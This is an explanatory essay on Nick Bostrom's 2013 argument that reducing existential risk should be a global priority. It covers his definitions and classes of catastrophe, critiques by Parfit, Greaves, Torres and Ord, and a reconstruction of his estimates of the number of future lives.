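# Bostrom's 2013 case for existential risk reduction as a global priority

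## What did Bostrom claim in 2013, and where did the idea come from?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or fall permanently into a condition far worse than it could have reached. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in the February 2013 issue of the journal *Global Policy*, he argued that reducing such risks should be the first priority of impartial altruism, the wish to do good for people in general and not only for one's own family or country. At the time he directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford that has since closed.

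Bostrom argues that anyone who wants to help humanity at large, without favouring particular people, should treat reducing existential risk as "a dominant consideration". He reasons that if the future could hold an enormous number of good lives, even a tiny cut in the chance of losing that future is worth more, on average, than almost anything else an altruist could do with the same effort.

Bostrom hedged this in several ways. He grants that there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe, and he limits his claim that preventing it dominates the others to "many aggregative consequentialist moral theories", which judge acts by their outcomes and add up the good in them. In his *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013), a short guide for general readers, he adds that the argument's moral assumptions are widely but not universally accepted, and that he has in mind only methods that break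 no moral prohibition. A 2011 version of the paper had a bolder title, *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity*, though its abstract matches the published one almost word for word.

### The definition

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to cause the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. An existential catastrophe is the event itself, not the risk of it.

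Bostrom's definition specifies "premature" extinction because humanity will die out eventually whatever we do. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that if our descendants lasted as long as thermodynamics allows, their end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. Bostrom goes further and calls such an ending an existential success, provided humanity has by then realized a reasonably large part of its potential.

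Bostrom writes "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than "human species" because he sees no reason to think that the biological category matches what we value. If our descendants changed so much that they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*, that might be good, depending on what they had become. By "intelligent" he means capable of language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Greaves explains that "life on Earth" would be too narrow, because people thriving on another planet after Earth became uninhabitable would have escaped the catastrophe. She adds that an unrelated alien civilization thriving elsewhere would do nothing to make up for our extinction, which is why the life must originate on Earth.

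The second half of the definition covers catastrophes that humanity would survive, which Bostrom compares to a lifetime prison sentence or severe brain damage for an individual. Applying this half requires some view of what makes a future good, because it uses the word "desirable", and Bostrom accepts that the concept is partly a value judgement. He sorts all existential catastrophes, including extinction, into four classes.

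Finally, Bostrom treats "risk" as relative to what we know. His example is an empty cave, which is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. He had made the same point in *Existential Risks* (2002) with the first atomic test, in 1945. Before the test, there was some concern that the explosion might set the atmosphere alight. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk of its day because the people deciding could not rule it out. This definition matters for his whole argument because he thinks that most existential risk comes from technologies that do not exist yet. There is no record of past disasters to count, so the probabilities can only be reasoned judgements. He reports estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the present century as fairly typical among people who have looked into it, and says they rest heavily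 on subjective opinion.

### Expected value and theories of value

Bostrom uses expected value to compare a small change in a risk with a certain benefit. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a flood has a 3 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people, and a new dyke would lower that chance to 2 per cent. Expected deaths fall from 300 to 200, so the dyke is worth as much as a rescue that saves 100 people for certain, even though there is a 99 per cent chance that it will make no difference to anyone. Bostrom's core argument applies the same reasoning to everyone who might ever live, instead of 10,000 people. This method may not be reliable when the chances are tiny and the stakes vast. In a footnote, Bostrom lists extremely small chances and infinite values among the unresolved problems of theories like his, but he doesn't try to resolve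 them.

Calculating expected value also requires assigning values to outcomes. Those values come from an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Two kinds of axiology matter most for this debate. On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose.

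Suppose a village has 100 people, each with a wellbeing of 10 on some scale, and 50 more people could come into existence, each with a wellbeing of 8, without affecting the others. On the total view, this would improve the outcome, because total wellbeing would rise from 1,000 to 1,400. On a person-affecting view it would not, because the original 100 would be as well off as before and the other 50 would have missed nothing by never existing. If the villagers instead died out and left no descendants, the loss on the total view would include all the later generations, while on a person-affecting view only what happened to the villagers would count.

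The claim that premature extinction would be enormously bad therefore follows quite naturally from the total view, as Greaves says, but it is much less clear what a person-affecting approach implies. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher whose work shaped this area, came to regard person-affecting principles as "deeply mistaken", given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years. But in the same paper he allowed that these principles are not obviously mistaken, because it is natural to doubt that something can be bad when it is bad for no one.

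An axiology only ranks outcomes as better or worse. Concluding that we ought to bring about the better ones requires a further principle. Total utilitarians add the principle that the right act is the one with the best expected outcome according to the total view. Someone could accept the total view and still think that promises, rights or special ties to living people limit what we must do to bring about better outcomes.

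### What the paper assumes

Bostrom works with a simplified version of one important class of theories, without trying to settle disagreements about axiology. He assumes that people's lives usually have significant positive value, and that this value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life of a given quality and length has the same value whenever it takes place and whether or not the person already exists.

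Together, these assumptions come very close to the total view, and the argument depends on all of them. If most future lives were not worth living, their absence would be no loss, and if value did not add up across lives, a larger future would not necessarily be much better.

Bostrom's assumption that a life has the same value whenever it is lived has a large effect on his argument. If we instead discounted the value of future lives by 1 per cent a year, as an economist might discount future money, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. A population of constant size over an endless future would then add up to roughly a century's worth of present lives, which we could weigh against ordinary projects. Many philosophers think it indefensible to value a person's life less merely because it comes later. Bostrom also declines to discount, but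 he takes this as a premise and does not defend it in the paper.

People who hold person-affecting views reject the last assumption, that it makes no difference whether a person already exists. Bostrom says one could relax the assumptions and add complications, but he calculates only the simplest case.

### Parfit's two wars

The idea behind the calculation is older than the term "existential risk". In the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asks the reader to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, but Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war. He believes most people would say the opposite.

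Parfit's claim depends on counting future people as well as the dead. In a world of 8 billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more, but the survivors of the first war could have descendants who continue human history. The second war would end that history. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If this possible history were compressed into a day, Parfit writes, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second (about four tenths of a second for 5,000 years of civilization).

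Bostrom quotes the comparison at length and thanks Parfit for comments on the paper. His quotation ends just before Parfit names two very different groups who would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would agree because extinction removes a vast sum of possible happiness. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought the destruction of mankind "by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes". The other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness. It cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community, and would agree because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in the future. Only the first group's reason can go into a calculation like Bostrom's.

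Bostrom returns to reasons of the second sort later in the paper. He cites Robert Adams, who proposed in a critical notice of Parfit's book that we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. Bostrom also mentions custodial duties to our ancestors and descendants, and the strong preferences that a catastrophe would frustrate. These outlooks give people who reject the total view a reason to care about extinction, but they do not establish that preventing it outweighs everything else. Bostrom concedes that the priority it deserves may vary substantially between moral theories.

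Parfit did not endorse the total view. In the same book, he argues that classical utilitarianism implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one of excellent lives. He looked for a theory of our duties to future people that avoids this conclusion, but said he had not found one. Bostrom's simplifying assumptions set aside a problem that Parfit, his main forerunner, considered unsolved.

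Bostrom added numbers to Parfit's argument, and a wider idea of what it means to lose the future. Parfit's comparison works only if the survivors of the first war eventually recover. If they instead lived on for a million years in scattered farming villages, most of what Parfit cared about would still be lost, and Bostrom's definition includes that case.

### From a new term to a priority

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, published while he was at Yale. Its definition already covers both extinction and a permanent and drastic curtailment of our potential, but lacks the words "premature" and "desirable", which appear in the 2013 definition. The paper also contains a first classification of the risks and a first version of maxipok, his rule of thumb that altruists should maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

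But his reasons for singling out these risks had a different emphasis, and several concerned our ability to manage the danger. We cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. Our institutions and habits developed in response to other kinds of hazard. Markets may supply too little safety, because everyone benefits from a safer world whether or not they paid for it. The last reason, given in a single sentence, is that counting the welfare of future generations multiplies the harm by a further factor, whose size depends on whether and how much we discount that welfare. By 2013 Bostrom had set the discount at zero, and this factor had become the centre of his argument.

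In 2002 Bostrom also gave a seemingly higher estimate of the danger, saying it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. He set no time limit, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 10 to 20 per cent for this century that he later reported. He added that even a 1 per cent chance would deserve very serious attention because of the stakes, and he later developed this argument.

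He first developed it in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a short article addressed to utilitarians. He argues that with very advanced technology, the accessible region of the universe could sustain a vast number of happy people, so each year of delay in reaching that point means a year of good lives is lost. He concludes that utilitarians should maximize the safety of technological development rather than its pace, even though the argument about delay seems to favor speed.

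Simple arithmetic shows why. If a future civilization would flourish at a steady level for a billion years, up to a fixed end date, starting one year late would lose a billionth of the total value. Raising the probability that it exists at all by one percentage point would gain 1 per cent of the total, as much as a ten-million-year delay would lose. Any delay we could plausibly cause or prevent would be far shorter. This is why the article, as quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page, turns "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" into the slogan "Minimize existential risk!" Bostrom still held this view in 2013, when he described even a delay of several million years as "brief".

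In the 2003 passage that the Alignment Forum quotes, Bostrom also made reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians. But his argument then weighed the chance that humanity ever colonizes space against how soon it does so. In 2013 he compares reducing existential risk with ordinary good works, such as saving a billion lives today, and argues that it matters more even if humanity never leaves the Earth. He also offers a reason that does not depend on the utilitarian sum. We may be badly confused about what is valuable, and if so we should want our descendants to have the knowledge, power and good sense to work it out and act on it. An existential catastrophe would take that chance away. This argument should appeal to many people who would never accept the total view, but without some estimate of what the chance is worth, it is harder to see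 how it could make existential risk the dominant concern and not just a serious one.

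## Which outcomes count as existential catastrophes?

Bostrom places risks of every size on one grid to show how existential catastrophes differ from ordinary misfortunes, then sorts the worst risks into classes.

### Scope and severity

Bostrom describes the seriousness of a risk by its scope (the size of the population at risk), its severity (how badly the event would affect that population), and its probability. Bostrom's grid uses scope and severity.

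Scope has five levels. A personal risk affects one person, a local risk affects a region or a distinct group, and a global risk affects all or most of the people alive. A trans-generational risk affects humanity for many generations, and a pan-generational risk affects all or almost all future generations. Severity has three levels. An imperceptible harm is barely noticeable, an endurable one does significant damage without completely ruining people's quality of life, and a crushing one kills people or makes their lives permanently and drastically worse.

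Car theft and a fatal car crash are both personal in scope, but the theft is endurable and the crash is crushing. A recession in one country and a genocide differ in the same way at the local scope. Existential risks are pan-generational in scope and crushing in severity. Bostrom notes that both scales could go further, to events that ruin the prospects of intelligent life well beyond the Earth and to conditions much worse than death, but he does not explore these possibilities.

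The examples come from a smaller grid that Bostrom drew in 2002, whose widest scope was "global". Ageing kills people everywhere, so it would have been in the same cell of that grid as an existential risk, even though humanity survives it as each generation replaces the last. According to Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, this case prompted Bostrom to add a level of scope for future generations in a 2008 version.

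Torres objects that the longer scale mixes two measurements. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how many people an event affects at one time, while the steps about generations describe how long its effects last. A survivable mutation in one person's germ cells has no clear place on the scale, because it affects a single person today but may pass to descendants for centuries. Torres would measure space and time separately. That would improve the grid as a general classification of risks, but it would not change the position of existential risks, which are at the extreme on both measures.

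Extinction counts as an existential catastrophe partly because it harms all future generations. That is true only if we count the people who would otherwise have lived, as Bostrom's assumptions allow.

### The four classes

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes according to what happens before and after technological maturity. He considers a civilization technologically mature when it has capabilities close to the maximum feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Such a civilization could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and create conscious minds that run on computers. It would count as mature even if it did none of these things, as long as it could do them easily and quickly.

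Bostrom draws the line at technological maturity because a civilization's capabilities limit how much good it can do. Mature technology would let it make better use of each unit of matter and energy, and space colonization would give it access to far more of both. A civilization can fail to realize most of its potential because it never matures and so lacks the means, or because it matures but then wastes or loses them.

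Human extinction, the first class, means that humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. One scenario in Bostrom's 2002 paper is an engineered virus with long latency and high mortality, which could spread widely before anyone noticed. Bostrom considers it far from certain that another intelligent species would evolve in the billion or so years that the Earth remains habitable, especially if the disaster also killed the great apes. Even if one did, it might not have the qualities we value.

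In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. This could happen in three ways:

- **Unrecovered collapse.** A nuclear war destroys industrial civilization and the survivors never rebuild it. Since we might expect them to rebuild eventually, Bostrom says that a plausible scenario must explain why they don't. They might, for example, find that their ancestors had already used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to extract.
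- **Plateauing.** Progress levels off far below maturity. A world government might block new technology and use constant surveillance and drugs that act on the brain to make rebellion impossible.
- **Recurrent collapse.** Civilization falls and recovers again and again. The cause would have to be strong enough to destroy global civilization each time, yet too weak to kill everyone, and it would have to recur whatever each civilization learned from the last.

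Recurrent collapse becomes less likely as the number of cycles grows. If each cycle had a 10 per cent chance of ending in maturity or extinction, the chance of the pattern lasting 50 cycles would be about half of 1 per cent.

A forum post, *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, argues that most stagnation is really premature extinction. A civilization that cannot leave the Earth will die out much sooner than it could have, and most of the lost value is in the time after it dies out. Bostrom similarly says in a note that stagnation might prevent us from outliving the habitable Earth. Keeping the classes separate is still useful because the decisive loss happens at the collapse, perhaps a billion years before the last person dies.

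Flawed realization means that humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Only a small part of the possible value can then be realized, and nobody can feasibly fix this. In the unconsummated form, humanity never puts its technology to good use. In Bostrom's example, machines without consciousness replace biological intelligence, and the world might be enormously rich but have nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. In the ephemeral form, things go well at first but are bound to degenerate. For example, humanity might split permanently into factions that burn up the resources of space in a race to colonize it.

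In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches technological maturity in a good state, but a later disaster, such as an attack by hostile aliens, destroys its prospects. Bostrom includes this class for completeness, since all we can do about it now is try to reach maturity in good order. He thinks the danger may be small, partly because few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, but we need to estimate it to know how much reaching maturity safely is worth.

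### Who counts as humanity?

Bostrom would not classify a world of unconscious machines as extinction, because he uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. Machines could be intelligent in his sense without feeling anything, so humanity would survive. Greaves's preferred definition of extinction adds the word "sentient", which would make the same outcome extinction. Both can call it a catastrophe, but they would classify it differently.

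In a harder case from Torres, someone copies the mind of a religious extremist onto a computer, and the copy multiplies into a society of superintelligent beings who share the extremist's beliefs. They kill every human, colonize the cosmos and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and flourished, so it seems that no existential catastrophe has occurred. Torres finds this conclusion unacceptable and suggests defining the affected group as the present population plus any future population we care about.

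Bostrom could answer that killing everyone alive while leaving the long-term future intact would be a monstrous crime but not an existential catastrophe, since he never meant the term to cover every terrible event. Or he could call the result a flawed realization, if the extremists' values exclude enough of what matters. The second answer is closer to Torres's proposal, because it also depends on which successors we have reason to value.

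The word "humanity" does not restrict whose welfare counts either. Bostrom suggests that if helping wild animals is an important value, a mature civilization that failed to help them might be a flawed realization. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity* reports that he did not intend this wording to exclude the value of other animals or the environment.

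### What changed after 2002

Bostrom's first classification used more colourful names for its four categories. A bang is a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, a society of beings with capacities far beyond ours. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives, but its form covers only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization evolves gradually but irrevocably until the things we value have completely or almost completely disappeared.

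Bostrom's older categories, such as bangs and whimpers, match the 2013 classes only roughly, because their definitions depended partly on how fast events happened. If birth rates fell for centuries until nobody was left, the process would be too gradual for a bang, and it could not be a whimper because no posthuman civilization had arisen. The 2013 scheme classes it as human extinction. Bostrom had classed conquest by aliens as a whimper, because destroying such a large civilization would take a long time. The 2013 paper puts it under subsequent ruination, however long it takes, and separates it from decline that was inevitable from the start.

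The change from posthumanity to technological maturity also removed an assumption about what our descendants must become. If they mastered every feasible technology but kept human bodies and minds for ever, their future would be a crunch under the 2002 definition. Under the 2013 definition, they would have reached technological maturity, and whether their future was flawed would be a separate question about value. Bostrom still says that permanently ruling out a transformation of human bodies and minds may itself be an existential catastrophe.

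Bostrom also changed his mind about whether an existential catastrophe must be bad by definition. In 2002 he wrote that we should not count humanity's voluntary extinction as an existential disaster if it really were better not to exist. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction, including any that are relatively benign on some theories of value.

### Facts and value judgements

This later position follows from how Bostrom defines his classes. Human extinction and permanent stagnation are descriptive, because an observer could in principle establish that humanity had died out or stopped short of maturity without any view about what is good. Identifying flawed realization or subsequent ruination requires such a view.

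Almost everyone would agree that a future is dismally flawed if a few people live miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers go unused, but other cases are much harder to judge. In 2002 Bostrom observed that many people now alive would like to live to see a posthuman world. If their survival makes up a large part of what is desirable, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, because almost all of them would have died by then. Whether such a transition counts as an existential catastrophe therefore depends on whose interests define "desirable".

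Descriptive definitions avoid this problem, but Bostrom accepts that they can include outcomes that are not bad. One existential catastrophe might prevent another that was otherwise certain and would have been worse, and some theories of value allow for futures worse than extinction. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that most existential catastrophes would be bad, but anyone who concludes that we should prevent a particular one still has to argue that it would be bad. This position fits slightly awkwardly with his own grid of risks, which starts from the idea that a risk is a prospect we evaluate negatively. By that standard, the chance of a benign extinction would hardly be a risk, even though the extinction itself would be an existential catastrophe.

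### How much loss is drastic?

Bostrom does not say how large a loss must be to count as "drastic". For flawed realization, he says only that humanity achieves a small part of the value it could have had. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, requiring that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). Convergence Analysis would define an existential catastrophe as the loss of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential and use a different name for smaller permanent losses.

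Greaves suggests that "a large fraction" might mean 90 per cent, but that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. The choice matters for losses between the two. If humanity ends up with 30 per cent of the value it could have achieved, the loss of 70 per cent is an existential catastrophe by the 50 per cent standard but not by the 90 per cent one. Maxipok divides outcomes into those that are OK and those that are not, so anyone who follows it needs a cut-off. An arbitrary cut-off does little harm if hardly any possible futures lie near it, but that is a substantial assumption.

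A drastic loss of potential can happen without an obvious disaster. Ord says that if our potential greatly exceeds what we have achieved so far, making the present state of civilization permanent would be an existential catastrophe. He compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child may not suffer today, but has lost most of what adult life could have offered.

### Does technological maturity smuggle in an ideal?

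Ord's comparison assumes that further technology would do for humanity what education does for a child. Critics of the concept say we cannot take this for granted. Torres traces "potential" to transhumanism, the movement for using technology to overcome human limitations, and points out that an anarcho-primitivist might think we would fulfil our potential by returning to hunting and gathering. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) say that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. They say it defines such risk as the loss of very large amounts of value, based on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share.

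Technological maturity concerns what a civilization could do, which partly answers the primitivist objection. Our descendants could give up their machines, live by foraging, and still be mature in Bostrom's sense if they could quickly take the machines up again. His argument from moral uncertainty also helps. If the primitivists are right, a capable and well-informed civilization could discover this and follow their advice. Hunter-gatherers who turned out to be wrong would have much less chance to correct the mistake.

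But that argument supports keeping the option of advanced technology, and it weakens as our uncertainty falls. Humanity might deliberate carefully for a thousand years and then choose to stop permanently, far short of technological maturity, in a stable and contented world. Bostrom's scheme would still count this as permanent stagnation, because it makes no exception for choices made for good reasons. He could reply that an existential catastrophe need not be bad, but maxipok is a rule for avoiding all existential catastrophes, so someone who applied it would treat this choice as the same kind of failure as extinction.

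On the total view, a peaceful civilization that stays on one planet forever may count as an existential catastrophe, since it would forgo an enormous number of good lives. People who reject the total view need some other reason to count it as one. Bostrom suggests that after reasonable deliberation most people would favour policies to reduce existential risk. That is plausible for nuclear war or an engineered plague, but much less obvious for a peaceful plateau. Here I think critics have a strong objection that few people share Bostrom's assumption, although an unpopular assumption can still be true.

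### From lost potential to lost expected value

Even people who agree about values can disagree about what it means to lose potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to make escape impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counted, the eruption would be the existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition correctly dates the catastrophe to the takeover, when the worst of the damage occurred.

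Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the story so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping the takeover. Denying that the takeover is an existential catastrophe would leave out the kind of event we want to prevent. But if we call it one and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

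Suppose a free and flourishing future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth nothing. Before the takeover, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of the good future, so the expected value is 80. The takeover cuts that chance to 1 per cent and the expected value to 1, which is an existential catastrophe whatever happens next. If the last chance of escape then disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe, because it removes all the remaining expected value. If humanity does escape, expected value rises sharply. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, and the chance of one an existential hope.

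Greaves, whose paper appeared in the journal *The Monist* in 2024, uses a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow to compare a wider range of definitions. An ex post definition looks at how things actually turn out, and an ex ante definition looks at the prospects given the relevant probabilities. "Potential" could also mean the value of the best future that is still possible. The definitions disagree about whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe:

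| What makes an event an existential catastrophe | If the regime lasts | If humanity escapes |
|---|---|---|
| It is the extinction of humanity | No | No |
| It greatly lowers the value of the best possible future | No | No |
| It causes the loss of most of the future's actual value (ex post) | Yes | No |
| It causes the loss of most of the future's expected value (ex ante) | Yes | Yes |

Greaves rejects the best-possible-future reading because a 1 per cent chance of freedom should not stop the takeover from counting as an existential catastrophe. Taken literally, this reading might exclude even extinction, since an extremely improbable quantum fluctuation could bring humanity back. She also considers defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity acted as well as possible, but many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophic because we do not expect humanity to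 act well in them. She concludes that "potential", if understood in a way that takes probabilities into account, amounts to expected value.

She thinks an ex post definition is reasonable but has some odd results. Helping a stranger across the road might change who meets whom, and therefore who is born, and a century later one of those people might become a permanent world dictator. The help would then seem to count as an existential catastrophe, because it brought about the loss. We could exclude such cases by requiring the loss to be predictable, but that would bring the definition close to an ex ante one.

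Greaves states the ex ante version as an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

where E(now) is the present expected value, E(C) is the expected value if C happens, X is immediate and painless human extinction, and α is whatever we take "a large fraction" to be. With the numbers above, extinction worth nothing and α at 90 per cent, the takeover costs 79 and the threshold is 72.

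The difficulty is how to calculate E(C). Suppose a dictatorship is already in power and its leaders have secretly made it permanent. Everyone else thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance of this and is otherwise sure of overthrowing it, so they put the expected value of the future at 90. If they then discover the truth and we update on that discovery in the usual way, expected value falls from 90 to zero, and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves would prefer to say that the discovery is only evidence of one. She therefore favours a different operation, counterfactual imaging, which changes only what C would cause. Discovering that the dictatorship is permanent does not make it permanent, so on this calculation the expected value stays at 90.

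Expected-value definitions can also have the odd result of counting a temporary disaster as an existential catastrophe, because they do not require the loss to be permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tormented people this century, after which everything returns to normal. The loss of expected value could equal that from extinction. Bostrom's definition excludes this case because humanity's potential survives. Greaves suggests that we might require the loss to be permanent, to keep attention on realistic dangers.

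Not everyone has moved to ex ante definitions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) strictly separates outcomes from probabilities and argues that a low estimated chance of recovery does not show that a collapse is irreversible. Bostrom's wording also remains in use, for example in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species* (2025).

These disagreements rarely change what we should do, since preventing a probable lock-in is worthwhile on any of the more plausible definitions. But they can lead forecasters who agree on every fact to give quite different estimates of existential risk. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a global dictatorship this century, and that humanity would have a 30 per cent chance of escaping it. On an ex post definition, only a dictatorship that humanity never escapes counts, so the existential risk from dictatorship is 3.5 per cent. On an ex ante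 definition, the takeover itself counts if it destroys a large enough share of expected value. It destroys about 70 per cent, so the risk is 5 per cent if the threshold is half and zero if it is nine tenths.

The choice of definition also affects what a defender of Bostrom's argument must prove. Defining an existential catastrophe as a loss of most expected value guarantees that the stakes are enormous relative to the future we can expect, but the defender must still show that a particular nuclear war or dictatorship would qualify. Bostrom's descriptive classes make it easier to say what qualifies, but the defender must then argue separately that so much value is at stake.

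## How does the size of the future turn into a priority for today?

Bostrom weighs the whole human future by expected value. He doesn't number his steps, but the argument needs these premises:

1. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, we should expect at least 10¹⁶ future lives (a one followed by sixteen zeros, or ten million billion).
2. Those lives would usually be well worth living, and their value adds up in full, whenever people live them and whoever those people turn out to be.
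3. An existential catastrophe would destroy all or nearly all of that value.
4. Lowering the probability of a loss is worth the size of the loss multiplied by the reduction in probability.
5. We can lower the probability of existential catastrophe by enough that the result is worth far more than any ordinary good we could do with the same effort.

Bostrom concludes that anyone acting from impersonal concern for humankind should treat reducing existential risk as a dominant consideration. Most of his calculation concerns how many lives are at stake, and he says much less about how far a given effort would lower the risk.

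### The Earth alone

The worst events of the past century give little idea of the scale of an existential catastrophe. The two world wars, the Holocaust and the Spanish flu are barely visible on Bostrom's graph of world population.

Bostrom's smallest estimate ignores space travel and artificial minds. He follows Parfit in supposing that Earth will stay habitable for a billion years, and assumes that at least a billion people, about an eighth of today's population, could live on it sustainably. That gives 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each.

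Suppose we lower existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. Multiplying this by 10¹⁶ lives gives 10⁸, so the reduction is worth as much as saving 100 million people for certain. If we counted only the 8 billion people now alive, it would be worth 80 lives, so almost all the value comes from future people.

Bostrom moves rather quickly from what is possible to what we should expect. He introduces 10¹⁶ as the number of lives that could exist, and soon treats it as a lower bound on the expected loss. But if humanity survived one danger and then had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting the full billion years, and otherwise died out soon, the expected loss would be nearer 10¹³ lives. The same cut in risk would then be worth 100,000 lives. The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued that the calculation must allow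 for the risks of later centuries. Bostrom can reply that the Earth is only the smallest case, and that even a slight chance of settling other stars would bring the expected number back above 10¹⁶.

### Other stars and other kinds of mind

Bostrom also gives two much larger estimates: 10³⁴ years of life for biological humans spread across the reachable universe, and 10⁵⁴ years for minds run on computers. He lists his inputs in two notes but does not show the multiplication, so the steps here are a reconstruction.

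Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, our descendants could reach only part of it. Bostrom puts the limit at 4.74 gigaparsecs, about 15 billion light years. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 1.3 × 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. At the density he uses, 4.55 × 10⁻²⁸ kilograms per cubic metre, the sphere holds about 6 × 10⁵¹ kilograms of ordinary matter, or 3 × 10²¹ times the mass of the Sun. He also gives a "luminosity ratio" of about 100. If this means one Sun-like star for every hundred solar masses of matter, about 3 × 10¹⁹ stars are within reach.

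For biological humans, Bostrom assumes one habitable planet per thousand stars, each with room for a billion people for a billion years. For minds running on computers, he uses the futurist Robert Bradbury's estimate that a star could power 10⁴² operations per second. He assumes a human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second and stars last five billion years on average.

| Step | Biological humans | Minds run on computers |
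|---|---|---|
| Stars within reach | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Average population per star | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Total population at one time | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Duration in years | 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Years of life | 3 × 10³⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ |
| Lives of 100 years | 3 × 10³² | 1.5 × 10⁵² |

Both totals match Bostrom's to within about a power of ten. He admits that several inputs to the biological estimate are debatable, but an error of a few powers of ten would still leave an astronomical number. The computer estimate has a different weakness, since its total is a number of lives only if minds run on computers would have experiences, and good ones. Neither figure is an upper limit, as Bostrom notes that known physics would allow up to 10¹²¹ irreversible computations if our descendants saved all the reachable matter and energy until the universe had finished cooling.

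One of the two slips in this part of the published paper's arithmetic understates Bostrom's result by a factor of ten billion, so correcting it strengthens his case. Bostrom gives the figure of 10⁵² lives only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, then values a cut in existential risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The product is 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives, but the paper gives "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰.

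He also equates 10⁵⁴ years of life with 10⁷¹ computational operations. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so at 10¹⁷ operations per second the total should be about 10⁷⁸. It looks as if he multiplied 10⁵⁴ by 10¹⁷ without converting years into seconds. This doesn't affect the argument, which depends on the number of lives.

The choice between the estimates matters more. Bostrom says one might argue that "even the tiniest reduction" in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives. On the Earth-only estimate, his example of a 10⁻⁸ reduction is worth only 100 million lives, and a reduction would have to exceed 10⁻⁷ to be worth more than a billion. With a 1 per cent chance of 10⁵² lives, any reduction above 10⁻⁴¹ would be enough. Whether such tiny chances should guide our decisions is the problem of fanaticism.

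### What a reduction costs

These figures estimate the value of reducing existential risk, but not what the reduction would cost. If a million dollars would save 200 lives through ordinary charity, then on the Earth-only estimate, the same money would do as much good by lowering existential risk by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. At that rate, a trillion dollars would need to lower the risk by only two millionths of one percentage point. It is easy to believe that a trillion dollars could achieve more than that, so the argument is hard to dismiss even for someone who distrusts the larger numbers.

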